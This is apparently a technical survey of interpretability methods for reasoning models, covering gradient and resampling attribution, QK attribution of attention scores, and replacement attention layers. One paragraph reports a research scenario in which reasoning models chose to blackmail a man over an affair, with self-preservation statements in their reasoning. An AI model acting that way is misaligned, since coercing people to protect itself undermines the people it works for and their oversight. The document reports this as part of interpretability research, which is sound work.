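Another approach is to consider the average outcome of many traces. A sampled token jumps from "7" to "8", but the probability of each token changes smoothly, and so does the average score over all the traces the model might write. Reinforcement learning relies on this to train models on sampled actions with the score-function estimator, also called the policy gradient.

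To use it for circuit discovery, give each component a dial *z*. At *z* = 1 the component has its normal value, and at *z* = 0 it has a baseline value, such as zero or its value on an altered input. Let *F* be the score of a finished trace, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\nabla_z\,\mathbb{E}[F(x_{1:T})] = \mathbb{E}\left[F(x_{1:T}) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_z \log p_z(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

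The average score is the sum, over all possible traces, of each trace's probability times its score. Only the probability depends on *z*, and its gradient equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The probability of a trace is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over them, which gives the formula. If *F* also depends directly on *z*, for instance because it compares the altered model's logits with the original's, we must add the average of the gradient of *F* with respect to *z*, holding the trace fixed.

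Suppose that in the earlier choice between "7" and "8", where "7" has probability 0.9, "7" leads to the right answer and *z* raises its logit one for one. When the sampler draws "7", the gradient of the log-probability with respect to *z* is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the score is 1. When it draws "8", the score is 0, so the trace contributes nothing. The score times the gradient averages 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is exactly how fast the probability of a right answer rises with *z*, whereas the gradient through the drawn token is zero.

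The gradient at the normal setting can be misleading if a component's effect levels off before *z* reaches 1. Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient over several settings between 0 and 1.

The main difficulty is variance. Suppose every trace ends correctly at every setting of the dial. The true gradient is zero, but each trace still contributes a sum of thousands of random terms that cancel only on average. The terms are uncorrelated, so if they are similar in size, the typical error grows with the square root of the trace's length. The error for 4,000 tokens is about 63 times as large as for one, and getting the same precision takes about 4,000 times as many traces.

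Subtracting the average score from *F* doesn't change the expected result and removes much of the noise, or all of it in this extreme case. A long trace may still be so sensitive to small early changes that no gradient predicts what a larger intervention would do.

*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) implements a version of this. The method weights each token's gradient by an advantage, an estimate of how much better than average the outcome was, and integrates from zero to the component's normal activation. It scores neurons and SAE features in the residual stream this way, averages over a small set of questions, and selects the highest-scoring components.

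Setting the top-ranked features of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to zero lowered its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 63.0% to 28.8%, while removing random features lowered it only to 59.8%. On a test of general instruction-following, removing the top-ranked features lowered the score from 12.1 to 10.8, and removing random ones lowered it to 9.8. The top-ranked features therefore matter much more to mathematical reasoning than to general instruction-following.

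Amplifying the selected features helped less. It raised MATH-500 accuracy to 66.0%, compared with 63.2% for random components. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was larger, from 24.8% to 35.4%.

Li and colleagues also compared their ranking of neurons with a more direct test that zeroed groups of neurons. Only about 30% of the top neurons matched on the Qwen model and 25% on a distilled reasoning model, but random selection and standard attribution methods did much worse, at 6% to 9%.

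In the formula as written, each term combines a token's probability with the activations at the step that produced it. The sum omits how those activations affect later tokens through attention, so the formula covers the visible route better than the hidden one. It also uses traces from the unmodified model at every setting of the dial, while the exact gradient would need new traces at each setting. The output is a ranking of components that tend to matter across many traces. It has no edges between components and doesn't explain why a particular trace turned out as it did.

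### Resampling a sentence

Resampling avoids gradients altogether. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace off just before a sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and look at the final answers. They compare these with the answers from 100 continuations that keep the sentence. The importance of sentence $S_i$ is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\right]$$

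where *A* is the answer when the sentence stays, *A′* is the answer when the model writes a replacement $T_i$, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The condition excludes replacements that mean much the same as the original. If the model answers correctly 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the importance is about 0.38. If the two distributions are identical, it is zero.

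The experiments used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on ten hard mathematics questions that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each question. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, which is close to the lengths that make full attribution graphs impractical. Resampling also takes a lot of compute. Generating 100 continuations for every sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens per trace, if the continuations are about as long as the text they replace.

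Under resampling, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt had the most effect on the answer. An older method, which interrupts the trace and forces an immediate answer, gave the highest scores to calculations. A calculation may supply the answer and still have little effect under resampling, because the model would have done the same calculation once it had chosen the plan.

In one trace, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started toward 20, reasoning that each of the five digits takes four bits. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, which led it to the correct answer of 19. Resampling showed that expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13. The forced-answer method missed this rise because the model couldn't yet give the right answer at sentence 13.

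Resampling measures the total effect of a sentence, including everything the model goes on to write because of it. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured how the predictions for later tokens changed. The two measures had an average correlation of 0.20, which rose to 0.34 for sentences less than five apart. We would expect a low correlation because only resampling includes indirect effects, but noise in the resampling and the unnatural state created by blocking attention probably lower it further.

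A model can also undo the intervention by writing the deleted idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea stays out of the trace, and count how many attempts this takes. They tested this in a staged scenario where four reasoning models could blackmail a man over an affair. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

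The effect of changing the text also depends on where the new text comes from. Macar and colleagues compared sentences the model produced on resampling with sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces. Sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns reduced blackmail much more when the model had generated them in context, in some cases eliminating it. Those that were handwritten or taken from other traces had average effects near zero. Testing a linked graph by typing a different number into the trace could therefore mislead researchers, because the model may treat the number as a mistake and correct it.

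Resampling can help a researcher decide where a graph would be worth the effort, although it doesn't show which features made a sentence likely or how the model used that sentence. In the base-16 example, the place to graph would be the start of sentence 13, where the model changed its approach. The resampled continuations also show how often the model makes that change from the same starting point. If the change is rare, a graph can show which features made it possible, but it happened in this trace partly by chance.

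## What do frozen attention patterns hide, and how can they be explained?

An attribution graph leaves out some causes of even the single prediction it covers. It holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what attention heads copied from earlier positions but not why they attended there.

Ameisen and colleagues give two short prompts on which freezing attention patterns ruins the explanation. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to the "Sally" logit, which shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because the name was in the text. Earlier research on tiny attention-only models explained how this kind of copying works. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (here "Aunt") and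 copies it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that on this prompt their method could be seen as a step backward.

The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options and to a feature that is active on the tokens after it. It doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as correct, which is what we want to know. Ameisen and colleagues write that they found many cases where frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless".

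Sometimes the gap is harder to notice. The 18-layer research model completes the invented acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mostly affects where heads attend. If so, a token that matters to the answer can be among the first things pruning removes.

Every edge that crosses positions leaves out which heads carried it and why those heads attended where they did. Newer tools often still don't explain why the heads attended there. For example, *DifFRACT*, the 2026 circuit tracer for image models, also fixes the attention probabilities at their recorded values.

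### A frozen weight that should have changed

Suppose a head at the current position can attend to two earlier positions, A and B. The current position is the query and the earlier positions are the keys. One feature at the query has activation 2. Another feature has activation 2 at A and 1 at B. The head's weights give this pair of features an interaction weight of 1, so the attention scores are

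$$s_A = 2 \times 2 \times 1 = 4, \qquad s_B = 2 \times 1 \times 1 = 2$$

and the softmax turns them into attention weights:

$$\alpha_A = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^2} \approx 0.88, \qquad \alpha_B \approx 0.12$$

If we halve the key feature at A, both scores become 2 and the head splits its attention evenly, 0.50 and 0.50, but a frozen graph keeps the attention on A at 0.88.

Now let position A also hold a "Sally" feature with activation 3, which the head copies to the output with an OV weight of 1. The graph shows an edge of 3 × 0.88 = 2.64 from "Sally" to the output. In the real model, halving the key feature cuts that contribution by 43%, to 1.50, even though the "Sally" feature hasn't changed. But the key feature has no edge to the output unless the head copies it too, so a reader of the graph would call it irrelevant.

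Unfreezing the attention and taking gradients through it doesn't fully solve this. The gradient of $\alpha_A$ with respect to $s_A$ is $\alpha_A(1-\alpha_A)$, which is about 0.105 here. Halving the key feature lowers the score by 2, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.21, while the actual drop is 0.38. The mismatch gets worse as the head's attention becomes more concentrated. If A's score led by 8 instead of 2, the attention weight would be 0.9997 and the gradient about 0.0003. The key feature would then seem to have almost no influence, although removing it could shift the head's attention elsewhere.

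### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, work with the scores before the softmax. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the query position and $x_k$ the stream at the key position, a head's score is

$$s = x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

Real models also divide by a constant, which we can fold into the matrix. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either vector as long as the other stays fixed. An SAE trained on the residual stream writes each vector as a sum of active features, a fixed bias vector *b* and a reconstruction error *e*:

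$$x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j d_j + b + e_k$$

Here *a* and *a′* are the activations at the two positions and *d* is a feature's decoder vector. Multiplying out gives

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i a'_j\,(d_i^\top W_{QK} d_j) + \sum_i a_i\,(d_i^\top W_{QK} b) + \sum_j a'_j\,(b^\top W_{QK} d_j) + b^\top W_{QK} b + \varepsilon$$

where ε collects every product that contains an error vector. Each term in the first sum belongs to one query feature and one key feature. In the example with A and B, the score of 4 is a single such term, 2 × 2 × 1. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution. They list the terms by size with the label of each feature beside it, so a researcher can read off which pairs raised the score and which lowered it.

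A large product between the query-side bias and a key feature indicates that the head tends to attend to that feature regardless of what is happening at the current position.

The equality is exact only for the score. If the model normalizes the stream before the attention layer, the method treats the normalization as linear too, using the values recorded on the input.

### Finding the heads that carried an edge

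A score is worth explaining only if the head affected the answer. This is hard to establish in a transcoder graph, because an edge can span many layers and the information may have passed through several heads in a row. At each layer, information can pass through any of 32 heads or stay in the residual stream, which makes 33 possible routes. Ten layers give 33¹⁰, or about 1.5 quadrillion paths, before counting the positions where a path could stop on the way. The backward pass that computes the edge adds up all these paths without separating them. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

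Kamath and colleagues get around it by "checkpointing": they place features at every layer, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in sequence. They tried three ways of doing this:

- multitoken transcoders, which replace an attention layer with features that each combine the attention patterns of several heads
- SAEs trained on the output of each attention layer, whose features join the transcoder features in the graph
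- SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer, with edges only between features in adjacent layers

They chose the residual-stream SAEs. The other two let reconstruction errors build up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

Unlike transcoders, residual-stream SAEs don't make the path through an MLP linear. The MLP part of an edge is now a gradient through the original MLP on one input, and we may learn little from it about the next input. Dunefsky and colleagues described the same problem with their example of Polish surnames. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that these attributions could turn out uninterpretable or highly specific to the prompt.

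In the new graph, an edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* one layer later has three parts, which pass through attention, through the MLP and straight along the residual stream. The attention part is a sum over the heads in that layer. Each head's term is its head loading:

$$L_h = a_s\,a_t\,\left(v_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\,v_s\right)\,\alpha^{h}_{t,s}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their decoder vectors. The product in brackets measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and α is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's.

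Suppose the activations are 3 and 1. A head with an attention weight of 0.88 and an OV match of 1.0 has a loading of 2.64. Another head puts all its attention on the source position but has an OV match of only 0.1, so its loading is 0.30. The second head would look more important in a plot of attention weights, but the first accounts for 90% of the attention part of the edge.

In practice, a researcher picks an edge, finds the heads with the largest loadings, and then reads the feature pairs behind those heads' scores.

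### Names and opposites

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores are higher for names, especially names of aunts and uncles. For this to work, the "Sally" token must already encode that it names an aunt. Another group of heads adds this information by attending from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt". Their scores come mostly from "first name" features on the query side paired with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. Both steps of the textbook induction circuit are therefore present, but the matching uses concepts as well as exact tokens.

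Kamath and colleagues then tested the explanation by turning down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only as an input to the QK circuits of the selected heads. Haiku stopped copying and predicted generic aunt names. The heads could still copy everything the token contained, so the effect must have come from a change in where they attended. This test is much more specific than deleting the features from the model.

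The steering had to include roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, which is a lot for such a simple behavior. This is probably because when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head further up starts to and compensates. When the attention patterns of all the other heads were frozen, steering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect, which supports this explanation. Removing a single head can therefore make it seem less important than it was on the original run.

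Several matches can also contribute to the same attention score. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text breaks off after the second "Mary", "Mary" features at the query interact with key features for the token that comes after "Mary". Separately, aunt-name features at the query interact with aunt-name features at the key. The cross terms between the two kinds are weak, so the score combines at least two independent comparisons. Kamath and colleagues found that other feature pairs contributed as well.

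Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" (big). The old graph had an edge from "small" features to "large" features but did not show what turned one into the other. Head loadings attribute most of that edge to a limited set of heads, and QK attributions show "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side among the causes. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model produce near-synonyms of "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

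*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a comparable result on an English prompt about the opposite of "large". Five query-key pairs in late layers carry 80% of the total absolute attribution between the "large" features and the "small" logit. The "opposite" features act on the keys, and features tied to the last token of the prompt act on the queries. In both analyses, a few heads account for most of the effect, and a representation of "opposite" contributes to their attention scores. The analyses differ on whether that representation acts through the queries or the keys, but they also use different models and prompts, so both could be right.

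### How a model picks an option

For the question about World War II, Ameisen and colleagues had guessed that the model marks the tokens of the right option with a "correct answer" feature, and that heads at the end of the prompt attend to this feature and copy the letter stored there. They had found three such features and shown by intervention that the features mattered, but their graph couldn't connect them to the attention. QK attributions make this connection by showing that the heads carrying the "B" edge match "correct answer" keys with a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The query-side bias adds to the score, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even without that context. Kamath and colleagues tested this by turning the "correct answer" features down on option B and injecting them into A or C, and report that the results supported the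 mechanism.

A later experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used 129 such questions, each with two options. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but when the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before the questions, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The "correct answer" features still favored the right option in 93% of cases, so the model usually still represented the correct answer, but the attention heads no longer attended to it reliably.

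A refusal feature at the query interacted with harm-related features at the keys, which lowered the attention score for the right answer. Suppressing that refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, and so did suppressing it only where a subset of middle-layer heads read it for their queries. A graph with frozen attention could show that the model had copied the wrong letter, but not the negative term in the score that caused the error. Because the right answer lost attention, the edge leading to it was weak or missing. This test is the strongest support for QK attribution so far because it covers many questions and acts directly on the attention step, though Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

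Adding the harm-related feature to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but the reverse experiment, suppressing it on the right option, didn't reliably restore the correct answer. The researchers suggest that the judgment of harm may be spread over many features and layers.

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that this can't be the whole mechanism. If the options come before the question, the model can't mark the right one, because later tokens don't affect earlier positions. But a 70B Llama 3.1 model still answers 91.8% of easy science questions correctly in this order, compared with 98.6% when the question comes first. In three Llama models, the heads that contributed most to the correct letter were nearly the same in both orders.

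The argument shows that models need another mechanism for some prompts. It is weaker evidence about what happens in the usual order, because a list of heads doesn't reveal which features set their attention. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined one of Haiku's answer-selecting heads on ordinary text. The head copies whatever the model has marked as relevant, in dialogue and sentiment classification as well as in tests, and the features involved differ by task. The same heads could therefore rely on "correct answer" features when the question comes first and on other features when it comes last. Running QK attributions on both orders would directly test whether the features differ, which the post acknowledges its analysis of heads can't determine.

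### Heads that compare two facts

Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall that bananas are yellow and compare this with the stated color, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

In both prompts, the deciding features get strong input from the token "banana", where much the same features are active (general noun features and a few about bananas). But different heads carry that input. "Concordance heads" turn it into a feature for plausible properties when the color is yellow, while "discordance heads" turn it into a feature for statements that don't fit when the color is red. A graph that sums over heads would show similar sources leading to opposite answers.

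QK attributions explain the switch. Pairing "yellow" at the query with "banana" at the key raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, while pairing "red" with "banana" does the opposite. The comparison therefore takes place in the attention score, which a frozen graph treats as given.

On the yellow prompt, the researchers injected a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one in the query input of these heads. Attention moved from concordance to discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads required larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several heads each check one aspect of a statement, and that a single clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

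The same heads respond to "18+5=23?". At "23", features for numbers that are five apart interact with the "5", and the signs of these interactions reverse when the 5 is changed to a 6. Again, the model doesn't seem to calculate the sum first. If these heads are also active when a model checks its own work, it could write "Let me verify that" without doing a second calculation. This is speculation, since the experiments covered only short yes-or-no questions.

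### What the feature pairs leave out

QK attribution explains one score at a time, but the softmax makes each position's attention depend on the scores of all positions. If one position scores 4 points higher than every other, it gets 53% of the attention in a 50-token prompt but 1% in a 5,000-token trace, even though the feature pairs and their contributions are identical. To hold 90% of the attention, it needs a lead of 6.1 points among 50 tokens and 10.7 among 5,000. In a long trace, explaining why a head attended to one position therefore also requires explaining why thousands of others received little attention.

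For just two positions there is an exact answer, because the logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights equals the difference of their scores:

$$\log\frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_B} = s_A - s_B$$

Subtracting one list of feature pairs from the other therefore explains why the head attended more to A than to B. But there are thousands of candidates for B, and someone has to choose which to compare with A. Kamath and colleagues compute the negative contributions at every position but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

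The feature pairs for the token a head attends to may not explain why it attends there. Luger and colleagues tested one such head on 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city listed. The country-specific part of the query has an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of the country's own cities and 0.01 with those of foreign cities. This part of the score therefore favors the foreign city by lowering the scores of the other cities, which a list of feature pairs for the foreign city alone would not show.

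Luger and colleagues also found that attributions on individual examples don't establish the general rule a head follows. One head attends between the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and its feature pairs fit that description well. But it attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this cutoff, which the researchers found by trying the years in turn.

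Position is another gap, because the interaction weight between two features can vary within a trace. Many current models use rotary position encodings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their positions. The product of two features then depends on how far apart they are. In a simplified case, a feature pair contributes 4 points at distance zero and rotates by 0.1 radians per token. It contributes 4 cos(1), or about 2.2, at ten tokens and about −1.7 at twenty. Real heads combine many rotation speeds, and the slow ones barely change the product over such distances.

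Kamath and colleagues state their equations for standard attention without this rotation. They expect the approach to extend to the common variants, and including the rotation for a known pair of positions is straightforward. They don't resolve how a head picks the most recent of several aunts. In a trace that restates the same quantity many times, picking the right mention may be the main difficulty.

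Ameisen and colleagues anticipated another obstacle, the number of feature pairs. With a hundred active features at each position, one attention score has 10,000 pairs, and one head at the last token of a 5,000-token trace has 50 million across all the positions it could attend to. Head loadings help a lot, because researchers only need to break down the scores of heads that carried an important edge. They can also add up the contributions for each feature separately, which turns 10,000 pairs into two lists of a hundred, but these lists no longer show which features matched, and that match was the explanation in the Mary Sue example.

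In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for a small number of interpretable subspaces shared by the queries and keys. A query and key that align in one of these subspaces produce a high score. There is less to list if a few subspaces cover most of what a head responds to.

Even a complete account of one head might not explain a behavior spread over many heads that make no sense individually. Ameisen and colleagues raised this possibility, but Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

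Finally, reconstruction errors in both the query and the key affect the attention score. If features made up 80% of the relevant part of the query and 80% of the relevant part of the key, feature pairs would account for only 64% of the score. This problem arose in the refusal experiments, where reconstruction errors interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers couldn't characterize.

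Errors also limit how far back the computation can be traced. Kamath and colleagues found that "correct answer" features draw attention to 1945, then looked for what had activated those features. The graph pointed to "1945" features on the same token and "end of World War II" features in the question, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions and they could trace no further. We therefore know how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but only roughly how it decides which option to mark.

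### Does long reasoning depend on this kind of attention?

Kamath and colleagues examined only short prompts, and Luger and colleagues note that heads that often attend over long distances are less studied. How much frozen attention matters for a reasoning trace depends on how often the model has to find something specific in the earlier text.

Some attention heads specialize in retrieving information from earlier in the text. The standard test for these retrieval heads hides a fact in a long irrelevant text and asks the model about it. A head scores highly if, when the model writes a token of the answer, the head attends most strongly to that same token in the hidden fact. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this score counts only literal copying, so it can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, such as when the model paraphrases.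 This limitation matters for reasoning models, which rarely copy an earlier plan word for word when they go back to it.

Bogdan and colleagues measured how unevenly each attention head spreads its attention from later sentences over earlier ones in the 20 long mathematics traces they used for resampling. They ignored pairs of sentences fewer than four apart. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a handful of sentences. These are largely the same heads from problem to problem, with a correlation of 0.67 between head scores on two halves of the data. Receiver heads attend most to sentences that plan, express doubt or check a result, and very little to calculations.

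Removing the receiver heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, so the model relies on them. They are less useful for finding the sentences that matter. The attention a sentence gets from receiver heads correlates at only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling. Head loadings might improve on this, since they account for what a head copies as well as where it attends.

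The clearest evidence on retrieval comes from a narrower task, in which Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count records scattered through about 10,000 tokens of unrelated text. Without a reasoning trace, some heads at the answer spread their attention over all the records at once, and the counts become unreliable as the number of records grows. With a trace, the model lists the records one at a time, and certain heads attend to the next record before each item. In one illustrated trace, about 90% of such a head's attention to records went to the right one.

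When these heads were switched off, the rate of failure to list the next record rose by 60 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 80 in Gemma-4-E4B. Switching off random heads in the same layers raised it by 10 and 7 points. The effect on the final count is harder to interpret because, although failures rose by 100 points in both models, switching off random heads also raised them by 37 and 57 points.

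Once the list is complete, the models no longer need the original text. Shan and colleagues erased the internal representations of the records in the prompt just before the answer, and accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Erasing the representations of the trace cut accuracy to 1% and 15%. So a graph for the final count would lead back to the list, and a graph for any item on the list would lead back to one record in the prompt. With frozen attention, neither graph would show how the model selected the next record.

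That choice depends on the model's internal state at the end of the previous item. When Shan and colleagues replaced the state after one item with the state after the following item, the model skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma. It then usually continued from the new place. In control trials, the skip happened 0 times with Qwen and 2 times with Gemma.

The transferred state contains both the running count and the content of the record just listed. The heads might use the count to find record number six, or they might use the content to find whatever follows the record about a particular city, as an induction head would. These explanations predict different query features behind the same attention pattern, so QK attributions could tell them apart. Shan and colleagues leave the circuit to future work, and counting is simpler than most of what reasoning models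 do.

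## Can attention layers be replaced or retrained to make them traceable?

QK attribution explains one attention head's score at a time, which works best when each head has a single function. Often, though, a function is spread across several heads. Kamath and colleagues, for example, had to steer many heads at once to stop Haiku from copying the name "Sally". To address this, researchers have tried replacing the attention layer with a trained substitute made of simpler parts, just as transcoders replace the MLP. They have also tried retraining the model itself to use far fewer attention connections.

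### Attention superposition

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a combination of neurons. This is called superposition, and it is why researchers train transcoders instead of reading neurons directly. Attention superposition is the same idea applied to heads. If a model has more attention behaviors than heads, a behavior may be spread over several heads, each of which may also take part in other behaviors.

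*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects the evidence for superposition in attention heads. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also copy tokens and complete acronyms. An earlier attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them. Features from SAEs trained on attention layer outputs often get contributions from several heads. In a toy model, two heads carry out five known behaviors, but this proves only that superposition is possible. The other findings suggest that it occurs in real models, although a head can look uninterpretable for other reasons, for instance because its behavior is rare in the texts that researchers checked.

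In an example with invented numbers, a model has to copy the name at position A and ignore the name at position B. Head 1 gives A an attention weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4. Head 2 gives A 0.1, B 0.4, and the remaining 0.5 to the first token, which contains no name. If head 1 adds the names it reads to the output and head 2 subtracts the names it reads, the two contributions from B cancel, and A is copied with a net weight of 0.5. Someone who looked only at head 1 would conclude that the model copies both names. QK attribution could explain in detail why head 1 attended to B, even though B has no net effect on the output.

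### Anthropic's early attempts

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes several attempts to find better units than attention heads. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

Their most ambitious idea was an attention replacement layer, a layer with many more heads than the original. They trained it to give the same output as the original layer for the same input, and added a penalty on complicated heads so that each head would ideally learn one behavior. The penalty they liked best on theoretical grounds was, for each head,

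$$\left(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ stands for the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which is small when the matrix uses few directions.

Because of the range of β, the penalty is lower when unrelated behaviors are in separate heads and related ones share a head. Suppose β = 0.75 and every direction has strength one. Four unrelated rules of the form "if this token came earlier and that token is current, predict a third" need four directions in each matrix if they share a head, so the head has a penalty of (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8. Four separate heads would have a penalty of 1 each, or 4 in total. An induction head that uses four directions to match tokens and four to copy them also has a penalty of 8, but splitting it into four heads that each copy one direction would repeat the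 matching part four times and raise the total penalty to 4 × 4^0.75, or about 11.3.

Some heads in the replacement layer did learn specific rules of this kind, and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues think this is most likely because they never got the training to work well. Running large numbers of heads efficiently was difficult, and the design had many settings to choose but no clear metric for choosing them. They still believed the approach could work, but not easily.

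They then tried an easier problem. A multitoken transcoder keeps the attention patterns of the original heads and learns only what information moves and which combination of heads moves it. It has three parts:

- an encoder, which computes the activation $a_i(s)$ of each feature *i* at each source position *s*
- a head-loading vector for each feature, which gives every original head *h* a weight $\ell_{i,h}$
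- a decoder vector $d_i$, which the feature writes at the position where the information arrives

The head-loading vector combines the recorded attention patterns into one pattern for the feature:

$$P_i(t,s) = \sum_h \ell_{i,h}\,\alpha^{h}_{t,s}$$

The transcoder uses this pattern to move the activations, and the decoder turns them into an output:

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_i d_i \sum_{s \le t} P_i(t,s)\,a_i(s)$$

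The weights can be negative. In the example with two names, a feature with weight 1 on head 1 and −1 on head 2 has a pattern of 0.5 on A and 0 on B, which describes the heads' combined effect. Jermyn and colleagues also included an artificial head that always attends to the current position, so that features could compute as an MLP does, without moving information between positions.

Multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features, trained on single layers of an 18-layer model, learned many features with clean attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2's in a long list of 1's or the first break in a repeating pattern of code. Another tracked negative sentiment that was about to be negated, and its output changed sign once the negation came. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads.

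The comparison most relevant to attention superposition restricted each feature to a single head. With this restriction, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features also looked worse, and more of them connected seemingly unrelated tokens. This is decent evidence that behaviors are spread across the heads of a layer.

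Attention behaviors may also be spread over several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contain what each head reads from a position before applying its output matrix. One SAE trained on both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. Any method that replaces one attention layer at a time, including the ones below, will represent such a behavior as two or more units.

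Multitoken transcoders can't explain why the model attended where it did, because they take the original attention patterns as given. To address this, Jermyn and colleagues tried a technique they call QK diagonalization. It trains one encoder on a head's queries and another on its keys, and allows the first query feature to interact only with the first key feature, the second with the second, and so on:

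$$\hat{s}_{t,s} = \sum_i q_i(t)\,k_i(s)$$

A softmax then turns these scores into a reconstructed attention pattern. If a hundred features were active on each side, there would be at most 100 products to read, compared with up to 10,000 pairs in QK attribution.

Jermyn and colleagues represented each query and key feature with a single number, and couldn't find a setup that matched the original attention patterns closely while keeping few features active. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the setup's performance. Adding more didn't help, and in versions trained on several heads at once, the extra features tended to cancel each other out. The induction features included one for surnames and another for syllables that start with C or K. The researchers suspected that attention patterns may need query and key features with more than one dimension.

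### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He et al. returned to the idea of a wide replacement layer and trained one successfully. Their Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) replaces an attention layer with thousands of heads, only a few of which are active at any position.

First, each Lorsa head computes queries, keys and an attention pattern like an ordinary head, with its own learned weights. Second, it reads a single number from each position, by taking the dot product of the stream $x_s$ with a vector $w_v$. An ordinary head in Llama-3.1-8B reads 128 numbers. Third, it averages these numbers using its attention weights, which gives the head's activation at position *t*:

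$$z^h_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha^h_{t,s}\,(w^h_v \cdot x_s)$$

Fourth, the layer keeps only the *K* heads with the largest activations at that position. Each of these writes its activation times one fixed output vector, and the layer adds the results:

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top } K} z^h_t\,w^h_o$$

Training minimizes the squared difference between this sum and the original layer's output. The result is close to a transcoder for attention, because each head has one activation and one output direction, like a transcoder feature. The difference is that a head's activation can come from earlier positions. The sum in the third step also shows how much each earlier token contributed.

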